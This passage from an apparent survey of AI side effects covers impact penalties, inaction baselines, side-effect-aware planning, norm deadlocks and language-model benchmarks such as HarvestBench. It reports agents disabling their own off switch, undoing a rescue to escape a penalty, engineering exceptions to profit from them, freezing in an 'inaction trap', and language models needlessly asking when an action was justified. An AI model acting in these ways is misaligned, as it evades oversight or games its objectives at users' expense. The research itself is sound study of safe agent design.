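Suppose the user does lock both. Zhang and colleagues' robot stays where it is and tells her that no safe plan exists. Saisubramanian and colleagues designed a task-first agent that would go to the switch anyway, by the route with the lowest penalty within its slack. They criticise the stopping robot as unsuitable when people expect an agent to finish its task and minimise unavoidable harm, but they acknowledge that their own agent is the wrong choice when the harm is dangerous.

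Both criticisms are fair. Whether to continue depends on how much harm the least harmful policy does and how much the user loses if the task stays undone. The stopping robot refuses even if the harm is tiny, and the task-first agent continues even if the task barely matters. Each design is defensible when the factor it ignores is unlikely to change the decision.

Severity usually decides whether an agent should proceed when harm is unavoidable, because harm varies much more than the value of a typical errand. A car that stops whenever harm is unavoidable is useless in wet weather if every road has puddles, and most passengers would prefer it to drive on and splash as little as possible. But the car should not set off if every route carries a real risk of hitting someone. Saisubramanian and colleagues suspect that many side effects fall in between, serious enough to need attention but not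 serious enough to take the system out of service, and for those the other circumstances matter more.

One factor in whether a robot should ask first is whether the harm can be undone. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) proposes a standard for how agents built on language models should act on unclear instructions. An agent may act on an assumption if it has observed that the assumption holds, if the user has settled it, or if the agent tells the user while the action can still be undone. By analogy, a robot might cross a washable carpet and report it at once, but it shouldn't do the same with a box of glasses.

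The consequences of stopping also matter. Zhang and colleagues' robot asks all its questions before it moves, so when it gives up, it has changed nothing. An agent that discovers the problem halfway through may leave things worse than if it had finished. Even refusing to start is unsafe if the robot has to cross the carpet to reach the switch for an overheating stove.

To do the least harm, an agent needs a reasonably accurate penalty for each side effect, but to decide whether to stop, it only needs to know whether each one is acceptable. If an agent estimates harm poorly and can reach its user, it should stop and ask her.

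A robot that stops can still ask the user to relax a constraint. She locked the carpet and the door without knowing that this would rule out every route, and she may relent when she finds out. *Ask, Relax, or Act?* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) includes this step in a rule for language-model agents. The agent should act if some action is acceptable under every plausible reading of what the user wants. If each reading can be satisfied but no single action suits them all, it should ask. If the request is impossible as it stands, it should propose the least disruptive change to the constraints that the user permits. A robot following this rule would tell the user that it can't reach the switch without dirtying the carpet or opening the door, and ask which she minds less.

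Language models don't yet follow such a rule reliably. Li and colleagues found that models could recognise when they needed to ask or propose a change, but often asked or proposed one when they already had a justified action. *AgentAbstain* (2026) reviews earlier tests that found the opposite problem. In one, ten models asked for clarification too rarely, and in another, agents tended to invent missing details instead of asking for them. These findings could both be true, since a model can ask needlessly when it has enough information and still fail to ask when it doesn't. Zhang and colleagues' robot avoids both problems because it can compute whether it needs to ask, but this works only in a world small enough to model completely.

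An agent that stops may also have failed to find a safe way. *V³AST-Bench* (2026), a safety test for coding agents, therefore counts a task as blocked only if its designers can state which constraints rule out a safe solution. A weak agent's failure to solve it isn't enough. If an authorised repair would make the task possible, an agent that stops has not completed the task. The proof from the linear program meets the standard for a blocked task within the robot's model.

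### Which object to move

The user may prefer to keep her rules and change the room. Zhang and colleagues don't discuss this, but their blocking sets seem to show where to start. The robot is stuck because the user has locked every feature in at least one blocking set. To free it, she has to protect at least one object from each such set or move it out of the way herself.

If she has locked the carpet and the far door but allows the robot to move the boxes, only {carpet, far door} is completely locked. She can solve this by either putting a sheet over the carpet or opening the door herself. If she has locked the boxes too, {carpet, box 1, box 2} is also completely locked. The carpet is in both sets, so the sheet is still enough by itself, but opening the door helps only if she also moves a box. If the changes take different amounts of effort, she can add up the effort needed to clear each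 route and choose the route that needs the least. This would give a designer shaping the environment a short list of changes to try.

The right fix depends on why the user locked something. If she keeps the far door shut because of the cat, opening it herself is no safer, and she should cover the carpet instead. If she locked a box because it holds glasses, she can carry it carefully herself. The robot may also have stopped before asking about everything. If it never asked about the boxes and she opens the door, it will have to ask about them next.

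Earlier research on robot planning supports the general idea. In *Coming Up with Good Excuses*, Göbelbecker, Keller and colleagues (2010) wanted a robot to explain why it can't find a plan. In their example, a household robot in the living room is told to tidy the kitchen table, but the kitchen door is locked. A good excuse names a small change to the starting situation that would make a plan possible, such as unlocking the door. The change must not achieve the goal directly, so the robot can't suggest that the table should have been tidy already.

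Göbelbecker and colleagues prefer excuses that contain no unnecessary changes and, among those, ones that identify the root cause. If the robot could unlock a door with a key that is out of reach, the unreachable key is a better excuse than the locked door. When several good excuses remain, the robot picks the one with the lowest total cost. Göbelbecker and colleagues also showed that finding an excuse is in the same complexity class as planning, as long as an excuse can't add an unlimited number of new objects.

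Their robot looks for changes that make an impossible task possible, while the robot at the switch has routes it may not use. If the second robot's planner treats every forbidden change as physically impossible, the two problems become the same. When that robot refuses, it could then also say that a sheet over the carpet would be enough.

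## Vases, eggs and a conveyor belt: general penalties on impact

Asking a person about every object takes time, and people get tired of answering. An impact penalty avoids these questions by reducing the agent's reward whenever it changes the world in any way relative to some reference state. This is a problem because most useful tasks require changing something.

Krakovna and colleagues illustrate this with two tasks. In one, an agent has to get from A to B quickly, and a vase stands on the shortest path. In the other, it has to make an omelette. By default, the agent will break something in both tasks, and nobody can put a vase or an egg back together. But the agent can walk around the vase, whereas it can't make an omelette without breaking eggs. A good penalty should stop the agent from breaking the vase but still let it break the eggs.

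### One price for every change

With an impact penalty, the agent receives this at each step:

total reward = r − β · d(s; s′)

Here r is the reward for the task, d measures how far the current state s deviates from the reference state s′, and β is a scaling factor that the designer sets. β determines how much reward the agent must gain to justify one unit of deviation.

Suppose that walking through the vase saves two moves, each worth 1, and that an omelette earns 50. Breaking the vase and breaking the eggs each count as one unit of change, which carries a one-time penalty of β. The agent will break the vase if β is below 2 and the eggs if β is below 50, so with any β between 2 and 50 it correctly walks around the vase and makes the omelette.

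That range can easily disappear:

| Variant | Spares the vase if | Makes the omelette if | Values of β that do both |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | β > 2 | β < 50 | 2 to 50 |
| The way round the vase takes 60 extra moves | β > 60 | β < 50 | None |
| The omelette earns only 5 and its eggs count as three units | β > 2 | β < 1.7 | None |

A suitable β exists only if breaking the eggs earns more reward per unit of change than breaking the vase.

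Whether the agent could have avoided a change matters only through the reward. Avoiding a change by taking a detour loses the agent a little reward, while refusing an unavoidable change loses it the reward for the whole task. The penalty therefore deters avoidable changes and still allows unavoidable ones, as long as the task's reward is much larger than the reward lost to a detour. It can't distinguish necessary changes that people want from necessary changes that they don't. A robot that gets a reward of 50 for pushing a box across a wall-to-wall rug will dirty the rug, just as it breaks the eggs, because the reward outweighs the penalty.

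A hard rule would do worse here. Krakovna and colleagues point out that requiring the agent to always be able to return to its starting state would forbid making the omelette, however valuable it was. Training with a penalty and no task reward fails in a similar way. *RLVP* (2026) reports that this produced an "inaction trap", in which the agent incurred no penalties and never completed its task. The paper recommends using the task reward to drive the behaviour and the penalty only to influence how the agent completes the task.

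*Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still uses a single penalty weight, β. It subtracts β times an action's harm rate, measured against a reference action. It interprets β as a risk-aversion factor, but someone has to decide how risk-averse the agent should be.

### A box that has to be moved

The vase and the eggs belong to separate tasks. Sometimes a single task requires an irreversible change but leaves a choice between a mild one and a severe one. This is the case in the gridworld where a box blocks the agent's way. Here is a room of that kind:

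```
.  S  #  #
.  B  .  .
#  .  .  .
#  #  .  G
```

The agent starts in S and has to reach G. The hashes are walls, and the agent can push the box B but not pull it. If the agent walks straight down, it pushes the box into the corner below, where the box is stuck permanently, and reaches G in five moves. It can also go left, down and then right, which pushes the box to the right and takes seven moves. The agent can later push the box back, but it then stands on the far side of the box and can't return to S without moving it again. So every successful plan is irreversible, but the longer one does much less damage.

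Many methods penalise the agent for losing the ability to return to its starting state. Write R(s; x) for the reachability of state x from state s, which in this room is 1 if the agent can get from s to x and 0 if it can't. The unreachability penalty is then:

d(s; s′) = 1 − R(s; s′)

With the starting state as the reference, either push raises this penalty to its maximum of 1. If G gives a reward of 50, each move subtracts 1 and the penalty applies once, the corner plan scores 45 − β and the careful plan 43 − β. The corner plan is better by 2 whatever β is. Raising β far enough only stops the agent from moving the box at all.

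The same flaw makes this penalty as high for one broken vase as for a hundred. If the agent must break one vase to do its task, the penalty gives it no reason to spare the other ninety-nine.

### Measuring how much the agent loses

Krakovna and colleagues' remedy is relative reachability, which counts how many states the agent can no longer reach. It is the average loss of reachability over all states x:

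d(s; s′) = (1/|S|) Σ max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0)

|S| is the number of states. In the small room, a state consists of the agent's position and the box's position. From the start, the agent can bring about 60 such states, if we treat G as an ordinary cell. After it pushes the box into the corner, only 10 are left, because the box can never move again. After it pushes the box to the right, 47 are left. The penalties are 50/60 and 13/60.

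Attainable utility, which Alexander Turner and two colleagues proposed, uses side goals instead of states. The designer picks a set of arbitrary reward functions, and the penalty is the average change in how well the agent could do on each:

d(s; s′) = (1/n) Σ |V(s′) − V(s)|

The sum runs over the n reward functions, and for each one, V(s) is the most reward the agent could collect from state s if it pursued that function alone. Suppose there are six side goals, one for each cell the box can occupy, and each is worth 1 if the agent can get the box there. Pushing the box into the corner leaves only one goal attainable, while pushing it to the right rules out only the corner goal.

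| | Box into the corner | Box to the right |
|---|---|---|
| Moves to G | 5 | 7 |
| Unreachability | 1 | 1 |
| Relative reachability | 0.83 | 0.22 |
| Attainable utility | 0.83 | 0.17 |
| Total reward with relative reachability and β = 10 | 36.7 | 40.8 |

Both measures give the agent a reason to take the longer route. If standing still is worth nothing, the careful plan is best under relative reachability for any β between about 3.2 and 198.

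The careful plan's penalty of 0.22 is the unavoidable part, since no successful plan has a lower one. Every successful plan's penalty includes this amount, so it doesn't affect which of them the agent prefers. It does count against doing the task at all, and at a high enough β it makes the agent give up.

The two measures also differ in whether they penalise gains. Relative reachability, as defined here, penalises only losses, so an agent that unlocks a door incurs no penalty for its new options. Attainable utility penalises gains as well. Krakovna and colleagues note that either measure can be set to penalise only losses or all changes. In one test, the agent could disable its own off switch. When the reference was a world in which the agent did nothing, agents penalised only for losses disabled the switch, and agents penalised for all changes did not. This is probably because an agent that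 does nothing gets switched off, so staying on counts as a gain. But penalising gains also discourages changes that people want.

### What the gridworld tests found

So far, the reference has mostly been the starting state. Krakovna and colleagues compared it with two others. The inaction baseline is the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing since the start, and the stepwise inaction baseline is the state it would be in if the agent had done nothing instead of its last action.

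Two of their test rooms contain a conveyor belt. On one belt, a dish of sushi travels towards a hungry person, who eats it at the end. The agent has to reach a goal elsewhere and should leave the sushi alone. The other belt carries a vase that will break at the end, and the agent earns 50 for taking it off. The third test is the room with the box. The table gives the results for relative reachability and attainable utility:

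| Reference state | Sushi | Vase on the belt | Box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the task | Takes the sushi away | Saves the vase | Pushes the box to the right |
| Nothing done since the start | Leaves the sushi | Often saves the vase, then puts it back | Pushes the box to the right |
| Nothing done instead of the last action | Leaves the sushi | Saves the vase | Pushes the box to the right |

With the starting state as the baseline, the agent is penalized for every irreversible change, including those it didn't cause, so it stops the person from eating. The inaction baseline is a world in which the vase is broken. An agent that saves the vase is penalized for the difference at every later step, so it collects its 50 points and then puts the vase back on the belt to end the penalty. Only the stepwise baseline avoided both problems in every version tested. The unreachability penalty failed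 the box test with all three baselines.

An agent without a penalty scored 0.98 out of 1 on the vase test and 0.8 on the sushi test, so those two tests mostly check that a penalty doesn't make things worse. A penalty brought a large improvement only on the box test, where the unpenalised agent scored 0. The researchers also tried eight values of β between 0.1 and 300 for each penalty in each room, and kept the one that scored best on a measure of the designer's true preferences, which the agent couldn't observe. A designer who could measure those preferences in a real house would have little need for a general penalty. The tests therefore show that a suitable β exists for each room, but not that one value suits all three or that anyone could find a suitable value in advance.

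The method is also hard to scale. The researchers computed reachability between all pairs of states the agent had encountered, which is feasible only in tiny worlds, and used a perfect simulator to work out what would happen if the agent did nothing. They suggest computing reachability over a sample of representative states instead, and weighting states by how much people care about them.

### A vase the agent puts on the belt

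The stepwise baseline also has a gap. Suppose the vase is safe on a table, but it is in the agent's way, so the agent puts it on the belt. Two steps later, the vase reaches the end of the belt and breaks.

| Step | What has happened | If the agent had skipped only its last action | Penalty for an irreversible loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agent has put the vase on the belt | The vase is on the table | None, since the agent can still take it off |
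| 2 | The agent has walked away | The vase is on the belt | None |
| 3 | The vase is broken | The vase is broken | None |

By the time the vase breaks, the breakage is part of the "do nothing" baseline, so the agent is never penalized for it. The agent could have prevented the harm by leaving the vase on the table. But the harm would seem unavoidable if we looked only at the last step before the fall, when the agent may be too far away to reach the belt.

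Krakovna and colleagues' repair is to simulate inaction. After each action, the agent imagines doing nothing from now on, starting once from the current state and once from the reference state, and compares the two futures. To do this, it replaces the value V of a state by a weighted average over the idle steps that follow:

rollout value of s = (1 − γ) [V(s₀) + γV(s₁) + γ²V(s₂) + …]

Here s₀ is s, sₖ is the state after k idle steps, and γ is the discount factor. Let V be 1 while the agent can still save the vase and 0 once it is broken. If the vase stays on the table, the rollout value is 1. If it is on the belt and breaks after two idle steps, only the first two terms are nonzero, and the value is 1 − γ². The difference is γ², or 0.90 with γ = 0.95. The agent now receives 90 percent of the full penalty for a broken vase when it puts the vase on the belt, while it can still choose otherwise.

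An earlier version of this idea compared the two futures at a single later step and missed anything that happened after it. The sum covers every later step but discounts them. If the belt took 100 steps, the penalty would be multiplied by 0.95¹⁰⁰, which would leave less than 1 percent of it. The method also penalizes an agent that plans to take the vase back off the belt in time, because the simulated agent never does. Krakovna and colleagues argue for the method with examples but did not test how agents behave with and without it.

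Doing nothing is also a poor reference when it is dangerous. In one example, an agent is driving along a winding road, where doing nothing always leads to a crash. The crash would spill any coffee in the car anyway, so the agent gets no penalty for spilling it. Following the road would be a better reference, but someone would have to define such a default for every kind of task.

### Situations in which every option breaks a rule

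Researchers who teach agents to follow norms, such as traffic laws, have encountered the same problem. *Learning Normative Behaviour Through Automated Theorem Proving* (Neufeld, 2024) defines a normative deadlock as a state in which every possible action violates at least one norm. One way to enforce norms is to add a filter to a trained agent. At each step, the filter removes the forbidden actions, or leaves only the least bad ones if all are forbidden. In earlier experiments with the arcade game Pac-Man, agents with such a filter violated norms only in deadlocks.

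A filter of this kind can't keep the agent out of a deadlock, because it checks only the current step. In Neufeld's example, a self-driving car follows a one-way street that ends at a private road. The car must then either trespass or reverse illegally, and the filter can only pick one of these violations. If the car had taken the norms into account when it planned its route, it would have driven another way.

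Alcaraz (2026), in *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, a doctoral thesis, notes that agents in Neufeld's earlier work committed violations in deadlocks that they could have avoided. The remedy is to include violations in training, so that the agent learns which actions lead to trouble later. Neufeld's method minimises the expected number of steps with a violation over the whole run:

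E [Σ γᵗ · (1 if the agent breaks a norm at step t, otherwise 0)]

In the test, a merchant crosses a map to a market and must not enter areas where bandits attack. Every move has to bring it closer to the market, so it can't avoid the first dangerous area, but it can go round the second, and the trained merchant did. A further norm requires a merchant under attack to negotiate by giving up its goods. In the area it couldn't avoid, the merchant at first fought instead, because every action there already counted as a violation and fighting earned more. When Neufeld had it count the norms each action breaks and use that count to choose between otherwise equal actions, it gave up its goods.

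On another map, the merchant could enter the second dangerous area voluntarily or avoid it and be forced through two more later. It entered, which broke a norm it could have kept at that moment but led to fewer violations overall. A filter that allowed only harmless actions whenever one was available would have kept it out and led to more violations in total. But discounting limits this foresight. If each area counted as one violation and the two later ones came 20 and 25 steps afterwards, then with γ = 0.95 they would together count as only 0.64 of an immediate violation, so the merchant would avoid the single violation now and commit two later.

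Alcaraz mainly studies agents that create the conditions for an exception and then benefit from it. For example, a tram that may exceed the speed limit only when it is behind schedule waits at a stop to collect more passengers, falls behind, and then speeds. An agent could exploit a rule that excuses unavoidable harm in the same way, by making the harm unavoidable.

Under Alcaraz's test, an agent is responsible for an exception if it chose an action when another available action had a lower expected chance of causing the exception. The waiting tram is therefore responsible for its delay, while a tram held up by a fallen tree is not. Allowance must also be made for good reasons for causing an exception. In another example, a household shares energy with its neighbours and as a result falls under an exception that lets it buy more from the national grid. Alcaraz considers this acceptable because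 sharing was a legitimate aim in its own right.

The policy that earned the most reward behaved correctly in one of six small hand-built cases. The best of Alcaraz's three methods behaved correctly in all six, and all three methods made the tram leave on time. The cases are deterministic and have only a few states, so they mainly check that the definitions work as intended.

Whether an agent could have avoided a harm must therefore be judged from the start of its task. The formal definition of avoidability does this by considering whole policies rather than single actions. Anything that happened before the start belongs to the environment the agent was given. If someone else left a vase on the belt and it can't be saved, the agent isn't to blame. But if the agent put the vase there during its previous task, avoidability should be judged from the start of that task. The current state still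 matters for deciding what to do next, because an agent that has got itself into a deadlock should choose the least harmful way out.

### Adjusting the price while the agent works

Much of the work on such penalties in 2026 concerns how to set their size. In *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL*, Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler (2026) look for suitable punishments by training agents with punishments of different sizes and comparing the results on a measure the user defines. They don't rank norms in strict order because some risk of breaking the top norm is often unavoidable, and under a strict ranking an agent will then give up its task and all its other norms to reduce that risk even slightly. Their measure lets a large improvement on a less important norm outweigh a small loss on a more important one.

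Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, instead adjust the price during use. Their penalty is modelled on attainable utility, but several overseers, such as small language models, take the place of the side goals. Each overseer scores every action on offer, and the penalty is the total difference between an action's scores and those of a cautious baseline action. The agent picks the action with the highest value of its own score minus λ times the penalty. After each step, someone or something reports the harm ℓ on a scale from 0 to 1, and λ changes as follows:

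new λ = λ + η(ℓ − α)

Here α is the rate of harm the user will tolerate and η is the step size. With α = 0.1 and η = 0.1, a fully harmful action raises λ by 0.09 and a harmless one lowers it by 0.01, so λ stays level on average when one action in ten is harmful. This method avoids having to guess λ in advance, but it requires someone to recognise harm whenever it happens.

The method comes with a guarantee. Let λ* be a price so high that the agent always takes the baseline action. If λ starts at 0, the average harm over T steps is at most:

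α + (λ*/η + 1)/T

With λ* = 1 and η = 0.1, the second term is 11 percentage points after 100 steps and about 1 point after 1,000. The agent learns how heavily to penalize harm by doing some harm first, which is acceptable for small lies in a game but not for a rare disaster. Overman and Bayati acknowledge that their method is not well suited to such events.

They tested it on MACHIAVELLI, a collection of text adventures that comes with labels for unethical actions. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model from Anthropic, played the game, and five copies of the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 acted as overseers. In one game, over ten runs of 100 steps, the results were:

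| Target rate | Violations | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 21.5% | 54.0 |
| 15% | 12.7% | 55.5 |
| 10% | 10.9% | 49.0 |
| 5% | 6.2% | 39.5 |
| Always the baseline action | 0% | 35.0 |

The violation rates stayed near or below their targets. A target of 15 percent did not noticeably reduce the reward, although rewards varied a lot between runs. A target of 5 percent reduced the reward by about a quarter.

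The guarantee assumes that the baseline action is harmless in every state, which isn't true when every option does harm. Overman and Bayati handle this by defining an action's loss as the number of violations it causes beyond the minimum possible in the current scene. Their baseline is the action with the fewest violations, so an agent that always takes it scores 0 percent by definition, even in scenes where that action hurts someone.

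This is sensible for choosing among the options in one scene, but it measures avoidability from the current state. Suppose a player accepts a job as a smuggler's guard, which breaks no rule in itself, and in the next scene has to betray either the smuggler or a friend. The betrayal with fewer violations gets no penalty, and neither does taking the job, so λ never rises. To penalize taking the job, the loss would have to compare the harm of the whole run with the least harm of any run that completes the game from the beginning. That would require planning through the entire story, while the current method only has to score about five options at a time.

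## A truck that pollutes every road it takes

A robot truck has to drive to a factory, and it leaks oil onto every cell of the map it touches. Animals can't enter an oily cell. Every route pollutes some cells, so the truck's planner can only choose which ones, and therefore which animals lose access to something they need.

*Planning to Avoid Side Effects* (Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues, 2022) uses this example to define harm by what other agents can still do after the truck has finished. Relative reachability measures only what the agent itself can still do, so it misses harm to agents with different abilities. For example, a tall robot that puts an object on a high shelf can fetch it again, but a shorter robot can't.

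### Facts and actions

The truck's planner uses classical planning, which *Introduction to AI Planning* (2024) describes as planning in a world that is fully observable, deterministic and static (only the agent's actions change it). A state lists the facts that are true, and any fact not on the list is false. Each action has conditions that must hold first, facts it makes true and facts it makes false. For example, driving from cell a to the next cell b requires "truck at a". It makes "truck at b" and "oil on b" true and "truck at a" false.

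The goal lists only the facts that must be true at the end, here that the truck is at the factory, and leaves all others open. This has caused little trouble so far because people have usually written the model and the goal together and included only what the task required. In *An AI Safety Threat from Learned Planning Models* (2022), Klassen, McIlraith and Muise warn that models learned from data may contain many facts that the person setting the goal never considered.

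Klassen and colleagues define three kinds of side effect:

- A changed fact is one that the plan made true or false although the goal didn't ask for it.
- A blocked goal is one that another agent could reach before the truck's plan and can't reach after it.
- A broken plan is one that would have taken another agent to its goal before and no longer does.

Blocking another agent's goal breaks every plan for reaching it. A plan can also break even though the goal can still be reached by another path, and that agent must then notice the change and find the other path.

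All three definitions compare the world before the truck starts with the world after it stops. The animals move only after that, so nothing but the truck changes the world during the drive. This makes the starting state a safe reference, unlike on a conveyor belt, where objects move by themselves. But the comparison misses temporary changes. *Planning to Avoid Side Effects (Preliminary Report)* (Klassen and McIlraith, 2021) gives the example of someone who leaves the front door open while buying groceries and locks it on returning. It suggests adding up the changes over every step of the plan to catch such cases.

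### Three roads to the factory

A small map shows how the definitions lead to different routes:

```
#  #  B  #  #
S  .  .  .  G
.  T  F  W  .
.  .  .  .  .
#  #  R  #  #
```

The truck starts in S, the factory is at G, and the hashes are walls. The beaver at B may want to reach the tree T or the wood W, and the raccoon at R may want to reach the fountain F. The truck also leaves oil in the cells where it starts and stops. Each oily cell counts as one changed fact, and the truck having left S counts as one more.

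| Route | Moves | Facts changed | Goals blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight along the upper road | 4 | 6 | Tree and wood |
| Through the middle | 6 | 8 | All three |
| Round by the lower road | 8 | 10 | Fountain |

A planner that minimises changed facts takes the upper road and shuts the beaver in. A planner that minimises blocked goals takes the lower road, although it is twice as long and leaves more oil. No route spares both animals, because the truck has to cross the middle column, where it pollutes either the fountain or one animal's only exit.

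In the original example, the truck can also clean up to three cells after driving onto them. On the small map, cleaning one cell would be enough to keep every goal reachable. If the truck takes the upper road and cleans the cell below B, the beaver can walk down to the fountain and then sideways to the tree or the wood. But if the beaver always goes down, left and down to reach the tree, that plan fails because the cell on the left is still oily.

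### Turning harm into cost

Many existing planners can find the plan whose actions have the lowest total cost. Klassen and colleagues therefore rewrite each of the three aims as an ordinary least-cost problem with some extra bookkeeping.

To minimise the number of changed facts, they add an action that ends the driving once the truck has reached the factory. The planner must then tick off every fact that the goal doesn't mention. Each tick adds a penalty of 1 if the fact has changed and 0 if it hasn't. The complete plan with the lowest total penalty therefore begins with the route that changes the fewest facts.

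To check for broken plans, the program works backwards through each animal's plan to find what must be true for its remaining steps to succeed. The tick adds no penalty if those conditions hold when the truck stops. Otherwise, it adds a penalty equal to the weight that someone has given to that plan.

Blocked goals need more work, because the planner has to find out whether any path is left:

1. The truck reaches the factory, and a special action saves a copy of all the facts.
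2. The planner takes one listed goal and moves that animal towards it.
3. If the animal arrives, the tick is free. If the planner gives up, it pays the goal's weight.
4. The planner restores the saved facts and goes on to the next goal.

The weighted total for a route is:

cost = Σ w(g, i) · (1 if agent i can no longer reach goal g, otherwise 0)

With all weights at 1, the upper road on the small map has a penalty of 2 and the lower road has a penalty of 1. Klassen and colleagues proved in *Planning to Avoid Side Effects (Technical Appendix)* (2021) that all three translations give the right plans. If the lowest possible penalty is above zero, no route can spare every goal on the list, so the planner's result is also proof that some of the harm is unavoidable.

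These problems assign no cost to driving, and no slack limits the delay, so the truck would take a detour of any length to save one goal. Klassen and colleagues list action costs among the features that such planners still need.

### Blocked goals and broken plans in the tests

Klassen and colleagues tested the method on the wildlife map and on three standard planning domains, which they adapted so that several agents could get in each other's way. In these, aircraft carry passengers, robots paint floor tiles that nobody can stand on afterwards, and hoists move crates into depots. Every weight was 1. Added up over the ten distinct problems, the results were:

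| What the planner minimised | Facts changed | Plans broken, of 52 | Goals blocked, of 27 | Planning time per problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No side effects | 77 | 40 | 6 | 0.4–0.5 s |
| Changed facts | 50 | 33 | 4 | 6–20 s |
| Broken plans | Not reported | 11 | Not reported | 5–10 s |
| Blocked goals | Not reported | Not reported | 1 | 14–97 s |

Counting facts gave other agents little protection. On the wildlife map, it reduced the number of changed facts from 17 to 13, but the plan still blocked all three goals, probably because the truck cleaned cells that didn't open a path. In one tile-painting problem, it reduced the number from 6 to 2, but the new plan blocked a goal that the ordinary plan had left open.

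The evidence on blocked goals is thin, because ordinary planning blocked goals in only three of the ten problems. The evidence on broken plans is stronger. In two problems, though, trying to protect plans saved none of the three plans that ordinary planning broke, so no plan for the acting agent could have broken fewer.

The rewriting took up to 18 seconds more. It also scales badly, because the program writes out every possible action for every object. When the researchers added irrelevant duplicates to one crate problem, tripling the number of objects, the rewriting time rose from about 1 second to about 50. Minimising changed facts then took 164 seconds of planning instead of 7.

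### What the planner has to know

Like the robot that had to recognise rugs, the planner needs a model that includes the harm, which here is the oil. It also needs information about who else uses the place, what they may want and what they can do.

*Be Considerate* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2022) used agents that learn from rewards to test how much it matters whether an agent considers what others will be able to do. In one simulated kitchen, cooking contaminated the room, and the next cook had an allergy. An agent that considered only its own future tasks cleaned up in one step, but the next cook still couldn't use the kitchen. An agent that considered the next cook's needs took two steps to disinfect the kitchen, so the next cook could start work.

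The researchers wrote the lists of goals for the planning tests by hand. Some lists could come from experience, since most library visitors want to borrow a book, for example. The planner does not protect a goal missing from the list, and the truck may even block that goal to save a listed one. The planner also considers only the next goal someone will pursue, so it ignores what several visitors in a row will need.

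### Who bears the harm

Each weight can be the probability that a particular animal will pursue a particular goal next, in which case the planner maximises the chance that the next animal gets what it wants. The weights can also represent how important it is to keep an option open, even if nobody is likely to use it.

One can object that this presents a moral choice as a technical setting. On the small map, the truck spares the beaver if the weights of the tree and the wood add up to more than the weight of the fountain. If the weights are probabilities of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6, the truck takes the upper road and the beaver loses both its goals. Using probabilities as weights is also a moral choice, because it assumes that every blocked goal is equally bad. For example, a fire exit would get almost no weight because people rarely need it.

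Equal weights still favour the beaver, which counts double because it has two goals on the list and the raccoon has one. If the list contained "tree or wood" as a single goal, the upper and lower roads would tie.

The best reply is that every route on the map does some harm, so picking a route means picking a harm, whether or not anyone writes down weights. A truck that takes the shortest route still shuts the beaver in, and nobody has to justify it. Explicit weights let people see the choice and dispute it. People don't need to agree on exact numbers, because the route changes only when the fountain outweighs the tree and the wood together.

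People can also replace the weighted sum with another rule. Klassen and McIlraith show two cleaning plans for the original map that each save two of the three goals. The first leaves the beaver both of its goals and the raccoon none, and the second leaves each animal one. The weighted sum treats these plans as equal. *Being Considerate as a Pathway Towards Pluralistic Alignment for Agentic AI* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2024) discusses rules that would separate them, such as judging a plan by its worst-off agent or giving larger weights to agents who end up with less. Both rules favour the second plan. If the planner protects the animals' existing plans instead, it chooses the first, because the second sends the raccoon to the fountain by a new path.

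This answers the objection that weights hide the choice, but it doesn't settle who should set them. Judging each road by its worst-off agent doesn't help on the small map either, because one animal is left with nothing whichever road the truck takes. Comparing agents is also hard because, as Alamdari and colleagues acknowledge, their rewards may be on very different scales.

### Sealing the road or repairing the truck

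Someone who can change the environment may not need to choose between the animals. A mechanic could stop the leak, which in the model would delete "oil on b" from the effects of driving and make every route harmless. A road crew could instead seal the cell below the beaver so that oil drains away and animals can still cross. Sealing that one cell would preserve all three goals and let the truck keep its shortest route.

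The truck's planner can propose neither change, because it takes the list of actions and their effects as given and searches only for a good sequence of actions. Finding such a change is a task for environment shaping, which searches a list of possible changes. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024) describes environment design problems that can include changes to the effects of actions, their costs, the starting state and the robot itself.

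The options on that list limit what a redesign can achieve. *Generalising Planning Environment Redesign* (Pozanco, Pereira and Borrajo, 2024) presents a general program that searches for the smallest set of changes that serves a chosen aim, such as keeping an agent far from dangerous areas. Like much earlier work, it changes the environment only by removing actions. Closing roads can steer a careless truck onto the least harmful route, but it can't make unavoidable harm avoidable, because every remaining plan was already available. It can also backfire. If the authorities closed only the cell below the beaver, the shortest remaining route would run through the middle and block all three goals.

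A planner could choose to repair the truck if somebody added "repair" to its list of actions. In their 2022 paper, Alamdari and colleagues gave an agent a similar option, which was to build a fence around a neighbour's flower garden. When the neighbour's interests had no weight, the agent walked over the flowers. With a weight of 1 it went round them, and with a weight of 10 it built the fence, which carried a penalty of 50. The fence protected the flowers from everyone, but it forced a third agent to take a longer route to the exit.

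## Language-model agents tested on harm that costs something to avoid

The planners described so far use a number for each harm, supplied by a designer or learned from feedback. An agent built on a language model usually has no such number, so researchers have to test how much it will give up to avoid a side effect by offering it the choice and counting how often it picks each option. Several groups did this in 2026.

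### Two units of fuel or a dead pig

In *HarvestBench* (Brazilek, Tidmarsh and colleagues, 2026), a language model drives two tractors that carry corn to a barn. An autopilot steers and stops when something blocks the route. If a pig is in the way, the model can typically drive over it with no extra fuel, swerve using 2 units of fuel, or leave the pasture using 12. Hitting a rock uses 10 units and dents the tractor. Nine models played 30 shifts each and made 7,201 decisions.

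A model can always avoid killing animals in the game, because there is a way round every animal and each tractor has enough fuel to bring in the whole harvest without hitting anything. The instructions come in two versions, neither of which mentions animals. One lists crops, teamwork and morality as what the team will be scored on, without defining morality, and the other leaves morality out.

| Model | Animals run over, morality scored | Animals run over, morality not mentioned |
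|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.4% | 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.9% | 84.6% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 2.4% | 100% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4.5% | 98.4% |
| GPT-5 mini | 5.4% | 91.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 17.8% | No comparable run |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 38.7% | 100% |
| Mistral Small | 88.8% | 92.2% |
| GPT-4o mini | 98.8% | 98.8% |

Sparing the animals took little fuel. GPT-5.6 Terra met an animal about 24 times per shift, partly because an animal it spares is still there on the next trip. Swerving every time, at the usual amount of fuel per swerve, uses roughly 40 units, or a tenth of two full tanks. Terra also brought in the most corn, so it needed hardly any slack.

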